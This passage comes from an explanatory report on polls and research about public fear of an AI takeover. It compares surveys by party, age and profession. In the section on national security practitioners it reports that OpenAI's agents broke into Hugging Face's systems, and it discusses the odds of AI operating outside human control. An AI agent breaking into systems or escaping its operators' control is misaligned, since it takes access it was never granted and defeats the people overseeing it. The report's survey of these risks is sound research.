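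The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternatives. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and AI came last of the five named causes, with 4%. Nuclear war came first with 42% and climate change second, and the other two were asteroids and pandemics (8%). AI's share might be higher now, but a poll in which a third of Americans pick one AI danger over another doesn't show how either would rank against nuclear war.

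### How 73% and 10% can both be right

The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll is compatible with Pew Research Center's finding that only about 10% of adults rated AI's risks as high and gave human control as a reason. The same hundred adults could produce both results without any of them changing their mind between surveys.

Out of every 100 people Pew surveyed, 57 rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew asked only those 57 why, and about 10 of them mentioned control. When Quinnipiac asked everyone in its survey whether they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 73 out of 100 said yes.

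Even if those 73 include all 10 who mentioned control and all 43 whom Pew never asked for a reason, at least 20 others must have told Pew that the risks were high, given some other reason or none, and later told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. If everyone who rates the risks as high is also concerned about survival, the number rises to 47.

One of these people might be a teacher who tells Pew that her pupils have stopped thinking for themselves. When Quinnipiac asks about the survival of humanity, she says she is somewhat concerned about that too. If Quinnipiac then asked her to choose, she might well pick misuse, like the 52% who did.

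The two surveys were 15 months apart, so some of the gap may come from people who became more afraid in the meantime. The questions also don't match exactly, because AI could threaten survival without anyone losing control of it. But the example shows that the gap could exist even if nobody changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

### Whether the fear has grown

Only answers to an identically worded question can safely show a change in opinion. Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults. The share was 53% in September 2026, and the difference from March is well within the margin of error.

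So pessimism grew by about 11 points in the year before the alarming news of summer and autumn 2026, and apparently did not grow between March and September. People did not feel they had learned much more about AI over the year in which they became more pessimistic. The share who thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it went from 47% to 45% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September sample was 1,277 people, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, attitudes to AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, so opinion has not worsened steadily since ChatGPT appeared (Gallup, 2026).

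None of these repeated questions is about a takeover or extinction. Someone who became terrified of extinction in September might still expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily life, so their fear would not show up in Quinnipiac's figure. Fear of a takeover could therefore have jumped that month while everyday pessimism stayed the same.

Older polls about extinction are poor substitutes because the trend depends on which polls are compared. Fear seems to have soared between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports the share who believed in May of that year that AI could threaten civilisation. Fear seems to have hardly changed between that poll and Politico's 63%. Both comparisons involve different pollsters and differently worded questions.

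Two polls from early 2023 show how large such differences can be even a few months apart. Monmouth University found that 41% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and only 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities later found that 31% expected more harm and 48% more good. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile, and it had offered fewer possible answers. Rethink Priorities could not say which difference mattered. The 39-point gap in optimism is larger than the apparent rise in fear between YouGov's poll and Quinnipiac's, so that rise could also come from the questions. Quinnipiac could get a better comparison by repeating its survival question, word for word, in a month when AI is out of the headlines.

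## Why a takeover comes to mind so easily

The polls suggest that many people think readily of an AI takeover even when it isn't their main worry. The idea may come from films and novels, a habit of treating machines as if they had minds, the way people judge vivid dangers, experts' warnings, or reasoning about machines that become more capable than their makers. These explanations can all be true. Someone might learn the idea from a film, hear a scientist repeat it on the news, and decide after some thought that it is sound.

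### Films and novels

The takeover story is old, and writers keep retelling it. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, follows the plot from there to "Terminator" and "Westworld". It also gives practical reasons why the plot survives. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world makes a dull one. Film-makers need something to show on screen, so they usually give intelligent machines humanlike bodies. Studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier hits.

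The report grew out of four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. One presentation, based on a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles, identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. This is good evidence of what films contain, but not of what viewers take away from them.

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults online about hopes and fears drawn from stories about AI. They ran the survey several years before ChatGPT and weighted the answers to represent the country. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight short predictions in random order, four hopeful and four fearful. The predictions came from Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which sorted the themes of 300 works into pairs, each a hope with a matching fear. The table shows the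 answers about the four fears.

| Fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Alienation | Cater to people so well that they prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
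| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Many people had heard of the uprising, though fewer than had heard of the loss of jobs and human contact. But the survey asked whether they had come across each idea "in the media or in conversation", so they could have heard of it from a newspaper or a friend rather than a film. The wording was also mild, since a computer can become more powerful than people without rebelling.

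In a survey by Cave and colleagues, 622 people explained AI in their own words, as if to a friend, before they saw the predictions. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named "The Terminator". Cave and colleagues considered 14 answers too few to tell whether fiction shapes what the wider public thinks. The question also wasn't about fear, and people can be influenced by a film's plot without naming the film.

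Men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues tentatively link to science fiction's long history of catering to teenage boys. They found it harder to explain why people with higher incomes and more education knew the idea better, since British tabloids often illustrate harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

Even a strong link between watching science fiction and fearing robots would be hard to interpret, because people's existing interest in robots, or fear of them, may affect which films they choose. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects are complex and depend heavily on context. Fiction explains very well why people know the takeover story,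 but is a much weaker explanation of why some of them believe it.

### Treating machines as if they had minds

If people think a program has wishes, they may expect it to want power, as an ambitious person would. Everyday talk of models that "think", "decide" or "want to help" encourages this. Critics of such language often assume that it changes how people see AI, but few controlled experiments have tested this.

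Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did test it, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science or AI, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of excerpts from neutral articles, either about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with different wording. For example, where one version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

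Participants rated their agreement with three statements about losing control of AI before they read the articles, and with three different ones afterwards. For example, an early statement was that more advanced AI may become harder to override, while a later one was that people may no longer be able to turn it off. Average agreement fell in every group, but the later statements were more extreme and harder to agree with, so the fall doesn't mean that the articles reassured anyone.

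Everyone answered the same questions, so the useful comparison is between people who read different versions. Across both technologies, agreement fell by an average of 0.52 points on a five-point scale among those who read the human-like wording and by 0.55 points among those who read the plain wording, a difference of 0.03 points.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. For loss of control, the factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, so the results were about seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had the kind of effect they considered plausible. They treat factors below 3 as inconclusive.

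For language models alone, the factor was only 1.94. Agreement fell by 0.29 points with the human-like wording and 0.41 with the plain wording, a gap in the direction critics would expect. So the experiment gives decent evidence that human-like wording about film recommendations doesn't make people more afraid of losing control, but it doesn't settle the question for chatbots, which people can much more easily imagine having a mind.

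The wording of an article also may not change what its readers believe. About 89% of the participants had used a chatbot and may already have decided whether chatbots have minds. Hou and colleagues also had them describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Participants who read the human-like versions did not clearly increase their own use of human-like language more than the others did. If the articles didn't change how much people saw AI as having a mind, the experiment couldn't show how such a change would affect their worries. A single session also couldn't show the effect of hearing for years that computers think.

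### Vivid and uncontrollable dangers

People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called "availability". After a week of news about a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous, even if the odds have hardly changed. Nobody remembers a real AI takeover, but scenes from films might serve as examples instead.

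Paul Slovic and other researchers on risk perception found that how people feel about a hazard depends on more than the number of expected deaths. People tend to feel worse about dangers that seem catastrophic, involuntary and beyond their control, a quality these researchers call dread. Nuclear power is the usual example. An AI takeover has all these features, and lack of control is part of its definition.

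Availability and dread are well-established ideas, but the AI surveys described so far didn't measure how quickly a takeover comes to mind or how much dread it causes. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) provides some indirect evidence about vividness. It reports on a survey for the Royal Society in which people in Britain were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. A robot in the kitchen is easier to picture than software that directs police patrols. But people may also have reasoned that a car could run them over, while the police software would mostly affect somebody else.

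The dread explanation is hard to reconcile with the list surveys, in which superintelligence and rogue AI ranked near the bottom. If a takeover causes so much more dread than other dangers, people should rate it among their top worries. But they may dread a takeover when they imagine it and still give it a low rating because they consider it unlikely.

Availability fits Questacon better than Pew's survey. A takeover was the most common question at Questacon, but few American adults mentioned one unprompted to Pew. Other Pew respondents may still have thought of killer robots at once and then written down something more sensible as their main reason.

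### Warnings from experts and companies

People may also fear a takeover because prominent people repeatedly warn about one. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risks, even though these risks may come more from discussion among experts than from actual incidents. By September 2026, the people giving such warnings included the chief executives of AI companies.

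The tone of earlier news coverage doesn't fit this explanation neatly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites research that found coverage of AI was generally more positive than negative. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) describes public discussion of AI as driven mainly by companies looking for customers, and these companies had little reason to frighten people. Still, *Public Perception of AI* (2024) reports that a 2016 study of three decades of attitudes found growing fear of losing control of AI, along with growing hopes.

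The average tone of the news may not predict what readers remember, because one article about human extinction could stay with somebody longer than ten about better spam filters. News and fiction are also hard to separate. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets illustrate discussions of AI safety with the Terminator, so a reader who has never seen the film can still see its robot next to a scientist's warning.

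*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a nationally representative online survey. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box, something that releases troubles nobody can put back. The news may supply both hopes and fears, or people with strong opinions about technology may read more about it.

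In their experiment, Hou and colleagues also had a separate group of 97 people read explicit warnings about catastrophe. Their agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points, compared with about 0.35 among people who read the neutral articles on language models. The warnings may have left people a little more worried than they would otherwise have been. But Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the small group that read the warnings, and that result was inconclusive.

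Recent warnings can't explain where the idea came from, because Questacon's visitors were already asking about robots taking over the world in 2019. Stephen Hawking and others had spoken about it by then, but the leaders of AI companies didn't make headlines with the subject until years later. Experts have also warned the public about biased algorithms and faked videos for years, so expert warnings alone probably don't explain why people remember the takeover warning so much better.

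### Reasoning about more capable machines

People may worry about a takeover because they have reasoned about it. Humans are weaker than tigers but can keep them in zoos because humans plan and cooperate better. If AI systems came to plan, persuade and invent better than people, it isn't obvious that people would stay in charge. The AI wouldn't have to hate people, only have a goal that conflicts with what they want. People can follow this argument without training in computer science.

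The British survey offers some support. More people thought computers were likely to become more powerful than humans (30%) than thought it unlikely (16%). The same respondents were sceptical of other common science-fiction ideas, such as AI helping people to live forever, which 19% thought likely and 28% unlikely.

One problem with this explanation is that the four predictions respondents knew best were also the only four that more people thought likely than unlikely. (The other two were that AI would make life easier and that it would strengthen the military.) We can't tell from the survey whether people hear more about things that really are likely, or whether hearing a prediction often makes it seem more likely.

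Hou and colleagues also found that agreement with the statements about losing control fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. This difference of 0.37 points is more than ten times as large as the one between the human-like and plain wordings. That would fit with people worrying more about more capable machines. But the articles on language models also told readers that nobody fully understands how those models work. One of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, so some readers may just have remembered the article.

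Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest causes of the fear of a takeover, and they also blame films and the media. As evidence of "mass hysteria", they cite the almost 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But the number of signatures doesn't show why people signed, and they seem at least as likely to have signed because of what they read in the letter as because of films.

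Hilliard and colleagues find the fear puzzling because AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. But a 3% chance that everybody dies would worry many well-informed people. Knowing more about AI also doesn't seem to make people calmer. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that the British public had become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society while awareness and understanding of it grew, and that people often chose words such as "scary" and "worry" to describe their feelings. Both trends could have a common cause, such as more news about AI, but they still count against the idea that education would cure the fear.

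An idea that comes from fiction can still be reasonable. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public examine whether a frightening scenario is plausible, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and fairly consider ones that first seemed far-fetched. When Christine told Liron Shapira at Berkeley that AI might kill her children, she may have been reasoning quickly, remembering a film, or being polite to an interviewer with a camera.

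The biggest weakness of this explanation is that researchers have rarely asked people for their reasoning. When Cave and colleagues asked respondents to explain AI to a friend, 7.7% of the answers expressed anxiety. One person gave the start of an argument, "feel we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", but 36 answers were little more than "scary" or "creepy".

### Telling the explanations apart

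Comparing countries would be one way to test the influence of fiction. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), Western stories mostly show aggressive machines such as the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often presents a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. If films are the main reason people think of a takeover, Japanese audiences should ask about one less often than British audiences who see similar news. Cave and colleagues point to evidence that people in Japan and South Korea feel much more positive about AI as a friend, but someone who would enjoy a robot's company might still expect robots to take over. Countries also differ in much more than their films, so an experiment that randomly assigned people to different films and asked them an open question weeks later would be more convincing.

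A pollster could test whether people are repeating warnings by asking the same open question before, during and after a burst of news. Pew's June 2025 survey would be a suitable starting point. If the share of people who mentioned a takeover unprompted rose in September 2026 and fell again once news coverage declined, the warnings would probably explain most of the rise. A lasting rise would be harder to interpret, since the experts' arguments might have convinced people.

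An experiment could test whether people fear a takeover because they have followed the argument for it or are simply recalling "The Terminator". Researchers could describe the same very capable system to two groups and tell only one of them that its operators can reliably switch it off. If people have followed the argument, they should worry less after reading about the switch, provided they believe it. The switch should reassure them less if they are simply recalling the film. In a similar experiment, researchers could tell one group that the system has no wishes of its own, but they would need to check that readers had accepted this before measuring their fear.

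To test availability and dread, researchers would have to measure separately how quickly people think of a takeover, how likely they consider it and how terrible it feels. Hou and colleagues have come closest so far, by changing how articles describe AI while keeping their content the same. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys taken at a single moment, in which people can give the same answer whether their worry comes from films, newspapers or careful thought.

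### Why the easiest story to recall may not be the main worry

A story comes to mind easily when it is short, dramatic and familiar. How much a danger matters to someone depends on other things, such as how likely it seems, how soon it might happen and whether it would affect them personally. A mother at the beach, asked to name a danger of the sea, may well say sharks but spend the afternoon making sure her children don't drift out of their depth.

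The British survey shows the same split. Only 20% of respondents had heard the prediction that people would come to prefer AI to human company, but 51% were concerned about it once they read it. More than twice as many had heard of computers becoming more powerful than people, yet slightly fewer, 45%, were concerned about that. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't determine what people worry about.

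Respondents also said which predictions they expected to affect them within their lifetime. In each age group, 20% to 23% chose the uprising and 33% to 40% chose obsolescence. People can take a danger seriously without expecting it to affect them in their lifetime. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* similarly distinguishes perceiving a threat from fearing it, and treats perception as necessary but not sufficient for fear.

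Wider reviews of the research find a similar order of worries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) concludes that people mainly worry about jobs, privacy and loss of control, and that fewer fear existential risks. One survey it cites found that 34% of Americans thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. "Loss of control" may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the review's examples of autonomous or intrusive AI that makes people uncomfortable include smart locks. Someone locked out of her home by a software fault has a real worry about control, but at a lecture on AI she might still find it easier to ask about a takeover like the one in *The Terminator*.

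## How the worry differs between audiences

In the United States, voters on the left and right both fear that AI could destroy humanity, although the left fears it somewhat more. Party matters more when pollsters ask what the government should do. Recent breakdowns by age, gender, education and use of AI mostly measure general unease, which may come from worries about jobs or privacy, so they don't show who fears a takeover. In a survey, American national security practitioners put misuse first, as the public does, but many also saw a real chance of losing control of AI.

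How pollsters recruit people affects how far we can trust comparisons between groups. Pew Research Center, NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania recruit their panels at random. YouGov, Morning Consult and Public First mostly rely on people who have signed up to answer online surveys, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age and sex. Weighting can't correct for whatever makes somebody sign up. Even a good random sample becomes less reliable when pollsters divide it into groups, because a survey of 1,300 adults may include only about 200 under 30.

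### Political party

The gap between the parties ranges from nothing to about 25 percentage points, depending on the question. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), run for a think tank in February, asked about AI in the military. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The table also includes the Politico and AP-NORC polls from September.

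| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Poll | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% | Morning Consult | Volunteers |
| AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Random |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | Politico | Volunteers |
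| AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | Politico | Volunteers |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Random |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | AP-NORC | Random |

Politico's question about the destruction of humanity comes closest to asking about a takeover, although it would also cover a war that people started with AI's help. Its pollsters grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, so the table compares the left and the right rather than registered party members. The Blaze emphasises how closely the two sides agree, and 17% of each did think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the 11-point gap comes from the next answer down, "significant" risk, which 26% of the left and 17% of the right chose.

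Of the other questions, the one about lethal force measures whether people want a safeguard, and the one about AI's impact on the country measures general unease. With about 500 to 650 people from each party, the five-point gap on Annenberg's impact question could easily be chance, but the 22-point gap on regulation among the same people is much too large to be chance.

This helps to explain why two September polls seem to conflict. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. But CBS News concluded from interviews conducted about a week earlier that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

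Saying that AI is moving "too fast" is partly a judgement about danger and partly a judgement about policy. Someone can worry about AI without wanting to slow it down, perhaps because they trust companies to fix the problems or fear that China will get ahead. President Trump opposed a slowdown, so a Republican who called the pace too fast was also disagreeing with a president from their own party. In the same AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that it is important to keep AI under human control, a view people can hold without choosing between safety and speed.

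Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI can make people lazy and weaken personal connections. She also expected AI to keep progressing quickly but said, "the speed doesn't really bother me." A pollster who asked about her concerns would count her as worried, while one who asked about the pace of development probably wouldn't.

CBS News was describing a broader split between people who are generally optimistic about AI and people who are pessimistic. It found a clearer divide over jobs, because people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other things. The word "closely" is also compatible with a sizeable gap. If 75 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans say AI is moving too fast, someone who guessed that all 200 would say so would be right 125 times. Knowing each person's party wouldn't improve that score, because the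 Republicans are split evenly. A 25-point gap can therefore be real and important even when party is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

### Age

Two random-sample surveys of general unease about AI, both from the summer of 2026, seem to disagree about which age group is the most worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's late-June survey of 3,488 adults, 59% of people aged 65 or over felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group. In Annenberg's survey, which began a week earlier, people of that age were the least likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, at 30%, compared with 47% of adults under 30.

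The surveys may both be right, because Pew asked how AI in daily life makes people feel, while Annenberg asked what it would do to the country over ten years. A retired man who hates talking to his bank's chatbot on the phone may still expect AI to find new medicines. Annenberg's spring survey fits this explanation, since 63% of the oldest group expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 43% of the youngest.

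The pattern has also changed quickly. In 2024, only 39% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited, 20 points below the oldest group. By June 2026 the share had reached 55%, and the gap between the two groups had shrunk to four points. McClain and Park note that this was the first time a majority of young adults had given that answer.

Concern about jobs may explain some of the change. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing. None of this shows that under-30s are more afraid of an AI takeover.

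The closest evidence on age and takeover is still the pre-ChatGPT British survey of hopes and fears drawn from fiction. About a fifth of every age group expected computers to become more powerful than people within their own lifetime, even though a 25-year-old can expect to live decades longer than a 70-year-old.

Students' views are harder to assess, because most adults under 30 are not students. Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 were less likely than American voters to call the risk of extinction a global priority, but they attended one highly selective university, and young adults' general unease has risen a good deal since then. Their answers may be a poor guide to what students think now.

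### Gender, education and use of AI

In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters in April, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, as did 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents. These were among the groups with the most negative views. The pollsters selected voters at random, but favourability is another measure of general unease and doesn't show the reasons for it. A woman might dislike AI because she expects it to replace her at work or because her children use it to cheat at school.

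In the British survey, more men than women had heard of the idea that computers could become more powerful than people. That measures familiarity with the idea, not fear of it, so a lecturer who gets more questions about "Terminator" from men than from women can't conclude that men are more frightened.

The differences by AI use are clearer, although they also concern general unease. Annenberg divided its sample into people who had not used AI in the past month, light users (up to a few times) and heavy users (many times or almost every day). The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

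| Expected negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more positive about AI in general, but just as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs and privacy. Perhaps people who use a chatbot to learn Spanish become more hopeful about education, while nothing they do with it reassures them about their personal data. Annenberg did not ask about losing control of AI, so it's unclear whether heavy users worry less about that than other people do.

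Age is unlikely to explain the large gap in the first row. People aged 65 or over were the most likely not to use AI, at 34%, yet they were the least likely to expect a negative impact on the country. It is unclear whether not using AI makes people more negative about it, because people who already dislike AI may avoid it.

Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain why heavy users are more hopeful about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a volunteer sample of 5,154 adults, with quotas for traits such as age and gender. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. If each statement was simply right or wrong, both groups did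 about as well as random guessing would.

### Countries

To compare countries fairly, researchers need to ask the same question in each, and a good translation matters as much as a good sample. Most studies of attitudes to AI cover only one country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025, and only 10.4% compared several countries. The United States featured in 28.3% of the 251, followed by Germany (9.6%), Britain (9.2%) and China (8.4%). Japan, India and South Korea each featured in about 6%. The review's text gives figures for eight countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

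The review also found that almost no empirical studies had covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Takeover stories are usually about systems at least that capable, so a study of whether Indian patients would trust an AI diagnosis, for example, wouldn't show whether they fear that AI will escape human control. The reviewers searched with English terms, so they probably missed some work in other languages.

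Comparisons between national polls are unreliable because the questions differ. The Russian poll described earlier and Politico's American poll found majorities of similar size, but we can't tell from these figures which country is more afraid. A Russian could consider fears of AI escaping human control justified while expecting nothing worse than an accident at a power station. The American question was about everyone's death, which should make people less likely to agree, but the option of a "moderate" risk may have made them more likely to.

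Anthropic asked people in 159 countries the same questions in its interviews, but all of them used Claude. In countries where few people use AI chatbots, those who do may be unusually wealthy, educated or keen on technology, while users in countries where chatbots are common may be more typical of the population. A difference between Nigerian and American users could therefore reflect who uses Claude in each country rather than what Nigerians and Americans fear.

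### National security practitioners

The most detailed evidence on a professional audience comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, including retired generals and former senior officials at the National Security Council.

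These people don't represent the whole profession. The institute found them through its professional networks and suggestions from other participants. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for completing the survey. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may include too many people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project financially.

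When the participants ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed with 51%. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39% each. In the Clearer Thinking study of ordinary Americans, a similar item about handing decisions to AI ranked only seventh of 16. But that study measured personal concern and used a different list, so the practitioners aren't necessarily more worried about losing control.

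The survey also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of those who answered put it at 10% or higher. Answers varied widely, with a quarter at or below 15% and another quarter at or above 75%.

Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of "outside human control". The phrase could cover an AI agent that breaks out of a test and roams a company's network for a weekend, or only a system that nobody could ever switch off. Participants could reasonably give a very high probability on the first reading and a low one on the second. The survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants who counted such an incident would soon have had to say that AI had already escaped human control.

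They thought a catastrophe was much less likely than a loss of control, which suggests that many did not equate the two. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. The difference is more striking because these questions cover longer periods than the one about control.

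The participants also seem to have pictured control slipping away in ordinary institutions. In the section on warfare, 62% chose AI speeding up military decisions beyond what human commanders can handle as one of their top three concerns. An officer might then still approve every strike but have only seconds to check the software's recommendation. One participant worried about people "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI". When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

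Some public statements about the survey go further than its results. Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the launch event, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half of respondents put the chance at 33% or lower, though most agreed it was at least 10%.

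The survey's foreword likewise claims that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 people, which is 31% of the full sample. The 61% includes the 16% who chose the same range for both answers, whose exact estimate could be slightly below their exact limit. Another 24% of participants said they were too uncertain to set any limit.

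Corporate security chiefs are the closest audience to business leaders for which there is comparable evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a February 2026 survey of more than 1,500 security leaders by Darktrace, which sells cybersecurity software. In that survey, 96% agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also described attackers overwhelming security teams with new AI-assisted attacks. Both findings are about people using AI, for defence or misuse, so they don't show whether security chiefs, let alone chief executives, expect AI to escape control.

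### Legislators

Legislators who question witnesses about AI sometimes want to know whether the warnings are believable before they ask how a takeover would happen. In one exchange before the Canadian parliament's ethics committee, published by openparliament.ca, a witness answered a question about people who had worried about earlier technologies. The witness conceded that many of them had been wrong but said that some had been right, for example about nuclear weapons. The witness argued that AI was different because a system that could do the kind of thinking people do might "automate the process of automation".

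The same questioner had apparently also raised the uncertainty about when such AI would arrive. The witness agreed that forecasting technology is notoriously hard, and added that Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two early thinkers about intelligent machines, had already considered how people might control systems much smarter than themselves. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the worry is a recent fad, though it doesn't show that Turing and Good were right.

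In the other exchange, also on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio addressed disagreement among experts. He told the committee that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that possible outcomes ranged from fantastically good to human extinction. He said governments should therefore invest in understanding the risks and avoiding the worst cases, including "monsters that could turn against humans". He added that computer science could explain how each of these might happen, but he ran out of time before he could give the explanation.

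Two exchanges can't show what legislators usually ask, and committees choose witnesses partly for what they expect to hear. A lecture audience can ask about a takeover out of curiosity, but legislators may have to vote on a law, which gives them a practical reason to ask about timing, expert agreement and past false alarms.

Some US legislators have asked about a specific failure of control, the Hugging Face break-in. Members of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI after it happened, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Proposed laws vary widely in scope. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a separate proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting. In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of artificial superintelligence, The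 Blaze reported.

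## What AI researchers say worries them

AI researchers seldom name an AI takeover as their main worry either. When a team at University College London asked thousands of them in 2024 what worried them most about AI, they wrote more often about misuse, false information and lost jobs. But researchers, like the public, can sound calm or alarmed depending on the question. In another survey later that year, about half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

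### In the researchers' own words

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what the team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to an online repository since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

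These respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% of them were at universities or research organisations. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The rest included people who apply AI in another science or study its effects on society, so the sample covers more than the engineers who build chatbots.

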